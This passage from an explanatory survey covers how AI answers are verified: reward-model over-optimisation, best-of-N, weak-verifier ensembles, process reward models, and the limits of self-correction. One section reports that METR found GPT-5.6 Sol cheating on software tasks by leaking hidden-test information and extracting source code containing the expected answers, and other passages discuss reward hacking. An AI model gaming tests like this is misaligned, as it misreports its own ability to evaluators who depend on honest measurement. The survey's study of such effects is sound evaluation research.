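Its square root, *d*, grows very slowly, from about 1.2 at *n* = 10 to 2.4 at 1,000 and 3.2 at 60,000. Measured from the starting point, the gold reward followed the curve

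$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here α sets how fast the reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. The curve peaks at *d* = α/2β. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak comes at *d* = 2.5, or about 1,400 attempts, and by 60,000 attempts the gain is about 7 per cent below its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the curve from data up to *n* = 1,000 and then tested it up to 60,000, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted after the fact.

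Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance. A larger answering model did not noticeably change where the peak occurred.

Random error alone doesn't explain the decline. If the proxy's score were the true reward plus independent, bell-shaped noise, the highest-scoring answer would be chosen partly for its noise. The true reward would then rise more slowly than the score, but it would still rise. Gao and colleagues saw it fall, so their proxies' errors must have had some other pattern. One possibility is the pattern Yano and colleagues describe, in which a few wrong answers get very high scores.

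Gao and colleagues had no clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one:

$$\text{gain} \propto \sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

*M* is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and *K* is the KL divergence allowed to the optimiser. For best-of-N, *K* is close to the logarithm of *N*, so further attempts stop adding to the gain once there are roughly as many attempts as comparisons. More comparisons help, but slowly. If data is the limit, doubling the gain requires quadrupling log *M*, which means going from, say, a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

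Their proof assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of every other, so comparing two answers gives no information about a third. Real reward models do generalise, and the theory leaves most of that out. The rule still fitted experiments with real reward models closely, with R² between 97 and 99 per cent. Those experiments used at most 300,000 comparisons, all labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model instead of people, so the trillion is an extrapolation. Under the rule, best-of-N is limited by the information that went into the reward model, and extra computation at inference time doesn't add any.

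### Getting more from weak checkers

One way to limit over-optimisation is to trust extreme scores less. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that best-of-N falls short of a good answer by at most about the sum of two terms. The first shrinks as *N* grows, because the pool is more likely to contain a good answer. The second grows as √(*N*ε²), where ε² is the reward model's average squared error on ordinary outputs. A rare answer with a greatly inflated score barely affects that average, but best-of-N will select it if *N* is large enough.

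Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, works as follows:

1. Draw *N* answers and score them.
2. Use the scores to calculate a threshold, λ. An answer with score *r* gets the weight (*r* − λ)/β if it scores above the threshold and zero otherwise, and λ is set so that the weights average 1. (This β is a caution setting, unrelated to Gao and colleagues' β.)
3. Draw fresh answers one at a time, accept each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted.

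The pessimistic method caps its weights, which limits how much more likely it can make a rare answer, however high the answer's score. Best-of-N can make such an answer up to *N* times more likely. On GSM8K, with an open-source reward model, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as *N* increased, while the pessimistic method's accuracy levelled off.

Levelling off is about the best one can expect, because Huang and colleagues also prove that no method can eliminate the shortfall when the reward model is wrong. The method guarantees only a minimum accuracy, so accuracy that starts above that minimum may still drop towards it. The best β also depends on the reward model's error, which the user usually doesn't know.

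A second response is to combine several weak verifiers. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for this called Weaver. The gap in the title is coverage minus accuracy after selection. The study used 33 reward models and language-model judges, some far more accurate than others. Weighting the more accurate ones more heavily beat a plain average by up to 11.2 percentage points, but learning the weights in the usual way requires many labelled answers.

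Weaver estimates the weights mainly from how often the verifiers agree. If two verifiers make their mistakes independently and each is right 90 per cent of the time, they agree on 82 per cent of answers. If each is right 60 per cent of the time, they agree on only 52 per cent. With many pairs of verifiers, Weaver can work backwards from the agreement rates to each verifier's accuracy without knowing which answers are right. The calculation also needs the overall share of correct answers, which Weaver estimates from a labelled sample of about 1 per cent of the problems, often five to ten questions.

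When choosing among answers from Llama 3.3 70B, Weaver averaged 87.7 per cent accuracy across several reasoning and mathematics tasks, about the same as OpenAI's o3-mini. Saad-Falcon and colleagues then trained a single verifier of 400 million parameters to imitate Weaver's combined score. This verifier kept 98.7 per cent of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computation used for checking by up to 99.97 per cent.

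The method's main weakness is its assumption that verifiers make mistakes independently. Verifiers that make the same mistake agree with each other, so the method overestimates their accuracy. Iyengar's finding about the eight judges suggests that shared mistakes are common. Weaver's gains show that the assumption can be useful even when it is wrong, but Weaver can't detect an error that all its verifiers share.

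### When a run passes by cheating: GPT-5.6 Sol

False positives also affect attempts to measure what a model can do. In June 2026, METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks to estimate the model's 50 per cent time horizon. This is the task length, measured in the time a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids as cheating, and GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that detailed the expected answer.

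A program that only looks at the final score would accept such runs, so METR also has to check how the model got its result. The estimate then depends on what METR does with the runs that fail this second check:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
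| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each treatment has a drawback. Counting cheating runs as failures may penalize the model on tasks it could have solved honestly. Discarding them leaves no data for several of the longer tasks, which matter most for an estimate in this range. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for finding the answer instead of working it out. Tasks at this level are also scarce, with only five of the 228 designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

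METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied when it judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals on software and research tasks.

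## What do step-by-step reward models add, and where do their judgements come from?

Because a process reward model, or PRM, scores every step of a solution, a harness can abandon a bad line of working before the model finishes it. Engineers build a PRM in four stages:

1. Cut solutions into steps. The answering model usually writes one step per line, and a program splits the text at the line breaks.
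2. Label each step, for example as correct or incorrect.
3. Train a language model to predict the labels. It reads the problem and the solution so far, and outputs a probability that the latest step is good.
4. Combine the step scores into one score for the whole solution.

The second stage is the hard one, and the labels can come from people or from repeated attempts to finish the solution.

### Labels from people

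In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had a version of GPT-4 write solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset, then had people label each step as positive, negative or neutral. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

The labellers saw the correct final answer but no worked solution, and for most of the project they stopped labelling a solution at its first mistake. The researchers mostly gave them solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that had a wrong final answer. Such a solution must contain at least one step that the PRM has misjudged, so its labels are especially informative.

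A score from this PRM is therefore based on people's judgements of similar steps. The answer key also helped the labellers and determined which solutions they saw. Nobody marks steps at run time, but the score still comes from outside the answering model's weights.

### Labels from repeated completion

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) labelled steps without human labellers. They defined a good step as one from which a model can still reach the correct answer. To label a step, they cut the solution off after it and had a second model, the "completer", finish the solution several times. They then compared the final answers with the known one. The "soft" label is the fraction of completions that are right, so three out of eight gives 0.375. The "hard" label in that case is 1, because at least one completion is right.

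When the researchers labelled 160 steps by hand, the hard labels matched theirs 86 per cent of the time with four completions, but less often when there were more. This may be because each extra completion is another chance for a faulty step to be labelled good. If the completer has a 10 per cent chance of recovering from a faulty step, that step has a 34 per cent chance of being labelled good with four completions and a 57 per cent chance with eight. Soft labels don't have this problem, but they are noisy. If the true chance of success is one half, eight completions will produce two or fewer successes about one time in seven. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) addresses this with a PRM that also estimates how reliable each of its scores is, so that a search can use more computation on uncertain steps.

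A human label records whether a step is right, while a completion label records whether a particular model can reach the answer from that step. A valid step therefore gets a low completion label if it leads to a calculation too hard for that model. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) argues that a model that only checks correctness can overlook where a path is heading, so completion labels may be more useful for unfinished solutions.

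Math-Shepherd labels steps without human annotators, but every label depends on a known correct answer. The model that completes solutions from each step to produce the labels had also trained on worked solutions to problems from the same datasets, and it labelled less accurately when its training data excluded the questions it was labelling. People therefore supplied the guidance indirectly, through answers and worked solutions.

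A PRM trained on these labels beat one trained on PRM800K when both judged answers from Llama models on MATH. This doesn't show that automatic labels are better, because Wang and colleagues had four times as much data, and PRM800K contains GPT-4's solutions, which differ from Llama's. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective Than Scaling Parameters* that, with Google's PaLM 2, even best-of-N easily exploited a PRM trained on PRM800K. They too suspected the mismatch between models, and switched to completion labels.

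### Combining the scores

If the three steps of a solution score 0.35, 0.94 and 0.95, the product is 0.31, the minimum is 0.35 and the last score is 0.95. The product also penalises longer solutions, since five steps scoring 0.95 each give 0.77 and ten give 0.60.

The best rule for combining step scores depends on what the scores mean. If each score rates only its own step, the last score can be high despite an earlier mistake. If each score estimates the chance of finishing correctly from that point, the last score already takes the earlier steps into account. Lightman and colleagues used human labels and got 78.2 per cent accuracy on MATH with the product of the scores and 77.6 per cent with the minimum. Snell and colleagues used soft completion labels and did best with the last score. They think the type of label explains the difference.

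### One beam search, step by step

Snell and colleagues' beam search, which searches over partial solutions, scores *N* candidate steps, keeps the best *N*/*M*, samples *M* continuations of each and repeats. Suppose the problem is the equation 3(*x* − 2) = *x* + 8, whose solution is 7, with *N* = 4, *M* = 2 and invented scores.

| Round | Continues from | Candidate step | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
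| 1 | The problem | 3x − 6 = x + 8 | 0.90 | Keep |
| 1 | The problem | x − 2 = (x + 8)/3 | 0.70 | Keep |
| 1 | The problem | 3x − 2 = x + 8 | 0.35 | Drop |
| 1 | The problem | 3x + 6 = x + 8 | 0.20 | Drop |
| 2 | 3x − 6 = x + 8 | 2x − 6 = 8 | 0.92 | Keep |
| 2 | 3x − 6 = x + 8 | 4x − 6 = 8 | 0.30 | Drop |
| 2 | x − 2 = (x + 8)/3 | x − x/3 = 8/3 + 2 | 0.75 | Keep |
| 2 | x − 2 = (x + 8)/3 | x − 2 = x/3 + 8 | 0.25 | Drop |
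| 3 | 2x − 6 = 8 | x = 7 | 0.96 | Finished |
| 3 | 2x − 6 = 8 | x = 1 | 0.15 | Finished |
| 3 | x − x/3 = 8/3 + 2 | x = 7 | 0.90 | Finished |
| 3 | x − x/3 = 8/3 + 2 | x = 5 | 0.20 | Finished |

The program then adds up the last scores for each distinct answer. The totals are 1.86 for the answer 7, 0.20 for 5 and 0.15 for 1, so the program returns 7.

One wrong score can lead this search to the wrong answer. The candidate 3*x* − 2 = *x* + 8 is wrong because it doesn't multiply the 2 by 3. If the PRM misses this and gives it 0.95, the search keeps it, along with 3*x* − 6 = *x* + 8. The algebra after the mistaken line can be correct, so its continuations 2*x* − 2 = 8 and 2*x* = 10 might score 0.94 and 0.93. Both score higher than 2*x* − 6 = 8, at 0.92, so the search drops its last correct line. All four final answers will then probably be 5.

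Substituting 5 into the equation gives 9 on one side and 13 on the other, so a final check would reject these answers. But by then the search has no correct solution left to choose. Best-of-N with the same PRM could also have picked the wrong answer, but it would have kept any correct solutions until the end, when substitution could identify them.

Lightman and colleagues give a real example of a mistake of this kind, from a problem about dog walkers. The solution reached −16*x* + 48*x* − 4*x*² = 12*x*, then subtracted 12*x* from the left side but not from the right. It ended with 2 instead of 5, and the PRM missed the error.

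### Do step labels beat answer labels?

In Lightman and colleagues' main experiment, GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. The PRM's top choice was correct for 78.2 per cent of problems. An outcome reward model did only slightly better than majority voting, and the PRM's lead over both grew with the number of solutions. On 234 questions from science and mathematics exams released after the model's pretraining, the PRM was correct on 72.9 per cent, the outcome model on 63.8 per cent and majority voting on 61.3 per cent.

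The two reward models had different training data, so the researchers ran another test with smaller models, varying only the type of label. Their large PRM supplied the labels in place of humans. Step labels gave better results than whole-solution labels at every dataset size, probably because most solutions to a hard problem contain a mistake somewhere, so marking the whole solution wrong adds little information.

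The advantage of process reward models (PRMs) over outcome models is smaller on easier problems. An earlier study by Uesato and others found no clear difference in final accuracy on school arithmetic. When Wang and colleagues used each kind of model to choose among 256 answers from a Llama model, the PRM beat the outcome model by 4.1 percentage points on MATH but by only 1.4 on GSM8K, which tests school arithmetic. The PRM also has to be strong enough for the model it checks. A small PRM judging a large model's answers did worse than majority voting.

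Snell and colleagues found that their process reward model beat an outcome reward model even when they used only its score for the last step, so that it worked like an outcome model. In their case, step labels may therefore have helped mostly by making training more effective.

### What guided search gained with PaLM 2

Snell and colleagues ran the best-known study of search guided by a PRM, using PaLM 2-S* on MATH. The base model proposed the steps, and a version fine-tuned on completion labels scored them. They fine-tuned another version to revise its own wrong answers, because prompting alone wasn't enough. The gains therefore depended on extra training with known answers as well as inference-time computation.

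They sorted the problems into five levels by how often the base model solved them in 2,048 attempts. Overall, beam search beat best-of-N with small budgets but fell behind with large ones. The split by difficulty explains much of this. On the two easiest levels, beam search became less accurate as its budget grew, while best-of-N did not. On the next two levels, beam search was consistently better. On the hardest level, no method made meaningful progress.

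The harm on easy questions looks like the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. Some of the selected solutions contained repetitive steps, and others were only one or two steps long. The base model is often right on easy questions, so search can improve little and has more opportunity to exploit the PRM's mistakes.

Choosing the better method for each difficulty level used computation more efficiently. With PRM search, 16 attempts nearly matched best-of-N with 64, and with revision, 64 attempts beat best-of-N with 256. The fourfold reduction excludes the 2,048 attempts per question used to estimate difficulty. The revision model also turned about 38 per cent of its correct answers into wrong ones, so it needed a verifier or a vote to choose among its drafts.

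Snell and colleagues then compared the small model with one about 14 times larger that answered once, giving both the same total computation for training and use. If *R* is the number of tokens the model generates in use for each token of pretraining, the small model's inference computation can grow by a factor of

$$14 + \frac{3}{2}\cdot\frac{13}{R}$$

The factor is about 258 at *R* = 0.08 and about 16 at *R* = 11. A lightly used small model can therefore apply far more computation to each question, and in that case it often did better than the large model on easy and medium questions. The large model generally did better on hard questions or under heavy use.

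Whether the small model beat the large one also depended on the guidance. With majority voting instead of the PRM, it generally lost. With a PRM whose predictions were reversed a fifth of the time, it could still win on easy and medium questions under light use. Majority voting was also enough on such questions when the small model had been fine-tuned to revise, so in this case earlier training made up for the lack of a verifier.

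### Why DeepSeek abandoned step rewards

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that scored 97.3 per cent on the same 500 MATH problems with one attempt each. DeepSeek trained it on reasoning tasks with rule-based checks of its answers. The company used no learned reward model for those tasks because it had found that learned rewards were vulnerable to reward hacking, in which the model being trained learns to raise its score without doing better work. Retraining the reward model would also have taken a lot of computation and complicated training.

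DeepSeek tried PRMs early in the project but dropped them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history, lists DeepSeek's reasons: steps in general reasoning are hard to define, the correctness of an intermediate step is hard to judge, and using a model as the judge leads to reward hacking. DeepSeek also gave up on tree search over tokens, partly because the value model that guides the search was hard to train.

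The reward-hacking objection applies mainly to training, because a model can adapt to a PRM's flaws over thousands of updates, while best-of-N only selects from what a fixed model already produces. Wang and colleagues, using a much smaller model, got better results from training on step rewards than on outcome rewards. But on MATH, the same PRM then did slightly worse than majority voting at choosing among the improved model's answers. They suspected that the PRM was no longer good enough to supervise the stronger model. It would then need retraining, which DeepSeek wanted to avoid.

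*DeepSearch* (2025) later built tree search into the training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using rewards from the ends of the branches to assign credit to the steps. Its tests suggest that tree search can help in training, but they don't show whether it would help at DeepSeek's scale.

### Step checking since 2025

PRMs trained on step labels for one kind of problem don't transfer well to others. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a finding that existing PRMs usually failed to generalise to mathematics harder than GSM8K and MATH, and did worse than ordinary language models prompted to criticise each step.

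Many newer verifiers write out their reasoning before giving a score, which takes extra inference computation. They can also learn to check steps without step labels. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the verifier writes an analysis, labels each step and then predicts whether the solution is correct, but training rewards only that prediction. Its step checking still improves, because judging the outcome well often requires finding the bad step. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes two related methods: PRIME, which derives step rewards from outcome labels, and RL Tango, which trains the answering model and a step-checking verifier together on outcome rewards. As with Math-Shepherd, outcome labels replace human marking of individual steps, but these methods still need a way to determine which outcomes are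 correct.

Krasniqi, Vejsiu and Dervishi (2026), in *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling*, compared step-level and whole-answer checking directly. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH-500 and reported these accuracies:

| Attempts | Problems | Best-of-N with outcome model | Beam search with PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Easy | 88.3% | 85.7% |
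| 4 | Hard | 41.2% | 43.8% |
| 32 | Easy | 89.7% | 87.4% |
| 32 | Hard | 55.4% | 63.1% |

The pattern resembles Snell and colleagues' result, with step-level checking doing better on hard problems and worse on easy ones, though it is weak support. According to the text, the PRM wins at every difficulty with the larger budget, but the paper's figures contradict this. The accompanying theory defines difficulty as the chance of success, yet treats higher values as harder problems. The comparison also changes both the search method and the verifier, so it can't isolate the effect of checking steps. In the paper's overall results, a PRM that writes out its reasoning scored 75.9 per cent, against 76.1 for beam search with an ordinary PRM.

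Step checking may be more useful for agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by issuing commands. The closely bunched scores in *Agent-as-a-Verifier* were for whole agent runs on 36 terminal tasks, with a median score gap of 0.049. Those scores came from the method in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, which reports that verification improves with a finer scoring scale, repeated scoring and separate criteria.

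Each command an agent issues is also a natural step, which removes one of DeepSeek's objections. Checking a command before it runs matters more than checking a line of algebra, because running a command can do damage, such as deleting a file. *Mid-Harness* (2026) studies checks on individual actions in terminal tasks, with the same model proposing and verifying the actions.

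## Can a fixed model find and correct its own mistakes?

The least expensive way to check a model's answer is to have the same model check it. In intrinsic self-correction, the harness prompts the model to answer, criticise its answer and revise it, without a tool, answer key or other judge.

A revision can repair a wrong answer or spoil a right one. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, writes the resulting change in accuracy as

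$$\Delta = (1-A)\,r - A\,h$$

where *A* is the accuracy of the first answers, *r* is the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and *h* is the share of right answers that it spoils. Suppose a model repairs 30 per cent and spoils 5 per cent. If it starts at 50 per cent accuracy, it gains 12.5 percentage points. If it starts at 90 per cent, it loses 1.5, because it has nine right answers to spoil for every wrong one to repair.

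### When the answer key decides when to stop

Some early studies reported large gains from self-correction, but *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* showed that two of the best-known methods, RCI and Reflexion, had used the answer key. After each attempt, the program compared the model's answer with the key and stopped if they matched. This sets *h* to zero in Zhang's formula, because the model never revises a right answer.

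The 2023 study ran the procedure with and without the answer key. The model answered a question, then went through up to two rounds of reviewing its answer, writing feedback and answering again with that feedback in view. CommonSenseQA is a multiple-choice quiz, and HotpotQA's questions require combining several facts.

| Model | Test | First answer (%) | Key decides when to stop (%) | Two rounds without the key (%) |
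|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

GPT-3.5's gain on CommonSenseQA doesn't require self-correction. Each question has five options, and the model got 24.2 per cent of the questions wrong. A program that tried up to two of the four remaining options at random, stopping if one matched the answer key, would correct half of these errors and reach about 88 per cent accuracy.

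Without the answer key, every model was less accurate after two rounds of self-correction. On GSM8K, Llama-2's accuracy fell the most, from 62.0 to 36.5 per cent. The researchers tried rewording the request for feedback on two models, and neither improved. GPT-3.5 kept about three quarters of its GSM8K answers, and when it changed one, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than to correct a mistake.

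The study traced another apparent gain to a difference between the prompts. In a writing task from the Self-Refine experiments, revision raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1, but the feedback prompt contained instructions that the first prompt lacked. When the first prompt included those instructions, the model scored 81.8 on its first try, and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

### Finding an error and repairing it

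A model might fail to correct itself because it can't find the mistake, or because it can't repair a mistake it has found. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested the two abilities separately. They used PaLM 2 to generate step-by-step solutions to five kinds of simple task, such as sorting words alphabetically, and collected 2,186 solutions with the first wrong step marked. People without special expertise marked most of the tasks and almost always agreed. The researchers then tested whether five language models could identify the first wrong step, or recognise that there was no mistake. GPT-4 did best, with an accuracy of 52.9 per cent.

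To test repair, the researchers cut off each solution just before the marked mistake, had PaLM 2 write a different step there, and let it finish. This corrected 18 to 44 per cent of the wrong answers, depending on the task. Cutting at a random step corrected only 5 to 22 per cent. The method also made up to 11 per cent of the right answers wrong, because a solution can contain a wrong step and still end correctly. In one sorting problem, for example, the model left "hypochlorite" out of its list at the fourth step but included it in the final answer.

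Tyen and colleagues deliberately chose solutions that mostly ended in wrong answers, which favours any method of repair. They calculated that the rates for one task would raise a model with 50 per cent accuracy to 68.6 per cent, but lower a model with 99 per cent accuracy to 92.8. They simulated mistake-finders of varying quality, and on most tasks the repairs outweighed the damage once the finder was right about 60 to 70 per cent of the time. They also trained a small classifier, testing it on each task after training it on the others. It beat prompting on four of the five tasks, but its best score was 38 per cent.

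Correcting a mistake whose location is given doesn't show that a model can fix every mistake it can find. The location tells the model that there is a mistake and which steps to keep, so a fresh attempt from that point may succeed even if the model doesn't know what went wrong. *More Yap Less Meaning* (Igitkhanian and Arakelyan, 2026) tested a task that requires more understanding. Small models, of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, were shown their own wrong reasoning and the correct answer, and had to write a hint that didn't reveal the answer. When the same models retried the questions with these hints, accuracy rose by only 4.4 per cent on average. They retried only questions they had got wrong, so accuracy could not fall, and some of the gain may have come from having a second attempt. Writing a useful hint is also harder than fixing a solution, so the result doesn't rule out that models can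 make simpler repairs.

Models have still had difficulty finding mistakes in later tests. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggled to locate errors in students' solutions even when given a correct solution.

### Self-checking against a sound checker

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) compared how well GPT-4 judges its own answers with how well programs that are always right judge them. It used tasks for which such programs are easy to write. In the Game of 24, the model combines four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, it colours points so that no two linked points have the same colour. In Blocksworld, it plans a sequence of moves that stacks blocks in a given order, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same problem with the names disguised.

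Each task had 100 problems, and each loop ran for up to 15 rounds. In the last column, the model received no feedback and answered the original question from scratch until the program accepted an answer.

| Task | One attempt (%) | GPT-4 checks itself (%) | Program reports right or wrong (%) | Program names the first error (%) | Fresh attempts, program checks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 |
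| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 |

Self-checking made the results worse on every task except Blocksworld. In graph colouring, the main cause was that GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings and then replaced them with worse ones. Its written criticisms also mentioned nonexistent links between points. In Mystery Blocksworld it rejected 100 of 103 correct plans. In ordinary Blocksworld it rejected only 15 per cent of correct plans and accepted 19 per cent of wrong ones, which was accurate enough to improve the results.

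Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the feedback matters little, and that most of the gain comes from many guesses and a sound checker. Their figures support this for three of the tasks. In Blocksworld, however, the model scored 87 per cent when told its first error, against 60 when told only whether its answer was right and 68 when it started afresh each time. Accurate criticism can evidently help a lot when the model can use it.

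### The generation–verification gap

Whether a model can improve by judging its own answers depends on how much better it is at judging than at answering. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define a measure of this:

$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big) - J(f)$$

Here *f* is the model that answers, *g* is the model that checks, and *J* is average quality, which for right-or-wrong questions is accuracy. The checker gives each answer a score, û, and a rule, *w*, turns the score into a weight. The simplest rule gives weight 1 to answers above a threshold and 0 to the rest. The expression *f*[*w*(û)] stands for the answers after this reweighting, so the gap is the accuracy of the answers that survive minus the accuracy of all the answers. In self-checking, *f* and *g* are the same model. (Saad-Falcon and colleagues used the same name for a different quantity.)

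Suppose a model is right 40 per cent of the time, and its own check keeps 80 per cent of its right answers and 30 per cent of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it keeps 32 right and 18 wrong, so accuracy among the kept answers is 64 per cent, a gap of 24 points over the model's original accuracy. The gap would be zero if the check kept right and wrong answers at the same rate, however strict it was, and negative if it kept wrong answers at a higher rate.

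A model may be unable to check its own answers even when checking takes less work than answering, which is where a positive gap is easiest to expect. Checking a 4 × 4 Sudoku grid only requires confirming that each row, column and box contains the numbers 1 to 4 and that the given numbers are unchanged, while filling the grid may require trying possibilities and backing out of dead ends. When Song and colleagues tested models on 288 of these puzzles, only the largest models benefited from filtering answers by their own checks. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8 per cent, and filtering raised that by 17 points, but the three smaller Qwen-2 models had gaps of about zero. Song and colleagues suggest that most models saw plenty of mathematics being checked during training but little Sudoku.

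When a model checks its answer to a factual question, it may have no new information to use. If it recalls the wrong year for a treaty, it will probably rely on the same memory when it checks. On a set of factual questions, the gap was below one percentage point for every Qwen-2 model, even though the largest answered 41 per cent correctly.

Song and colleagues also studied how the gap changes with pretraining computation. The plain gap showed no clear trend, partly because a model that is nearly always right has little room to improve. They therefore divided the gap on each problem by the room left for improvement. In the example above, 24 points out of a possible 60 gives a relative gap of 40 per cent. On mathematics problems, the relative gap rose steadily with pretraining computation for some ways of checking, such as having the model reason before giving a score from 1 to 10. They conjecture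 that it rises linearly with the logarithm of that computation, though the slope differs between model families. For the smallest models, the gap was zero or negative with nearly every method.

### Recognising a fact before being able to recall it

The gap on facts is not near zero throughout training. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight open models invented facts, such as that "Hoibalbali" cures "Blue Striped Axzazari" disease, and tested them throughout training. The models learned to recognise a fact before they could produce it. For a period, they answered "Is Hoibalbali the cure?" correctly well above chance but almost never answered "What is the cure?" correctly. With more training on the same facts, recall caught up in most models and the gap closed.

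Further training on unrelated facts reopened the gap, because recall collapsed while recognition declined more slowly. When the researchers changed a fact, the models gave the new answer but accepted both the old and the new one as correct. Such a model would be unreliable at identifying which answer is out of date.

Davidson and colleagues saw a similar sequence when they asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 about stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither recall nor recognise the answer for events with little coverage, could recognise it for events with more coverage, and could do both for well-covered events.

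The studies measured different things, which may explain part of the disagreement. Davidson and colleagues mostly gave models a candidate answer, while Song and colleagues had models filter their own answers. A model may recognise a name it would never have come up with, but filtering can help only if the right name is among the model's attempts.

### Do shared weights explain the failures?

A common explanation for failed self-correction is that the same weights produce both the answer and the check, so the model repeats its mistake when checking. If so, a model from another family should make a better checker. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that it often does. Self-checking helped little on any task tested. Checking by a model from another family helped more, though the benefit shrank as the two models' solutions became more alike. Stronger models were also less useful for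 checking their own work but more useful for checking that of other families.

Shared errors can't be the whole explanation. They would lead a model to accept its own wrong answers, but GPT-4 accepted only 6.5 per cent of the wrong graph colourings and rejected nearly all the right ones. Song and colleagues also found that different ways of prompting the same model to check its answers gave only weakly related scores. For Qwen-2 72B, three methods had gaps of 2.1 to 2.5 points on their own, but keeping only the answers that passed all three gave a gap of 3.7. The weights were identical, so at least some of the errors came from how the question was asked.

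A more direct test, in *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), showed models the same error either as someone else's text or as part of their own output. The models often corrected the error in someone else's text but left it alone in their own. Across fourteen open models, this blind spot averaged 64.5 per cent, and appending "Wait" reduced it by 89.3 per cent, according to a summary in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026). The weights and the error are the same in both conditions, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the difference. *Self-Correction Bench* calls the blind spot "an activation problem rather than a knowledge problem" and links it to training data in which writers seldom correct themselves.

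These figures probably overstate how much "Wait" would help in practice. Part of the benchmark uses mistakes that the models made and failed to correct, so their score on their own errors is zero by construction. The blind spot measure also counts only cases with an error to correct, so it can't measure the harm to right answers that Wu saw.

### Repeating the loop

*The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025) had three small commercial models revise their answers to arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection tasks for ten rounds. Half of the 144 revision sequences included one outside check, such as a calculation, at the third round.

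Without the check, 55 per cent less text changed between rounds 6 and 7 than between rounds 1 and 2. Accuracy on the arithmetic and code tasks stayed flat or fell slightly, so the models were mostly settling on a wording. In the sequences with the check, the amount of change rose by 28 per cent immediately after it.

That rebound is weaker evidence for outside checking than it appears. DeVilling measured how many edits separate one version from the next, and a model that has reached the right answer should stop editing. New information in the prompt would probably change the text whether or not it improved the answer, and the study reports no matching rise in accuracy. Outside the checking step, the prompt told the models to improve their answers without adding new information, which may have discouraged substantial changes.

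DeVilling concludes that reflection without outside evidence can't reduce a model's uncertainty. The Sudoku result is a counterexample to the broad version of this claim. The puzzle contains everything needed to judge a grid, and the largest models' own checks raised their accuracy without further evidence. But a loop can't supply a missing fact. Repetition also gives diminishing returns when it works. In Song and colleagues' experiments, models trained on their own filtered answers had almost no gap left after two or three rounds, although that procedure changes the weights.

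### Which tasks benefit in 2026?

Self-correction now works well on some tasks that have explicit conditions to check. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models without tools, labels or human feedback. Its most checkable task was SAT, which asks for true-or-false values that satisfy every clause of a logical formula. It also used BBEH, a set of hard reasoning problems, and Codenames, a word game where the model must give a clue that points to several target words and avoids the others.

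| Model | SAT (%) | BBEH, multiple choice (%) | Codenames (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
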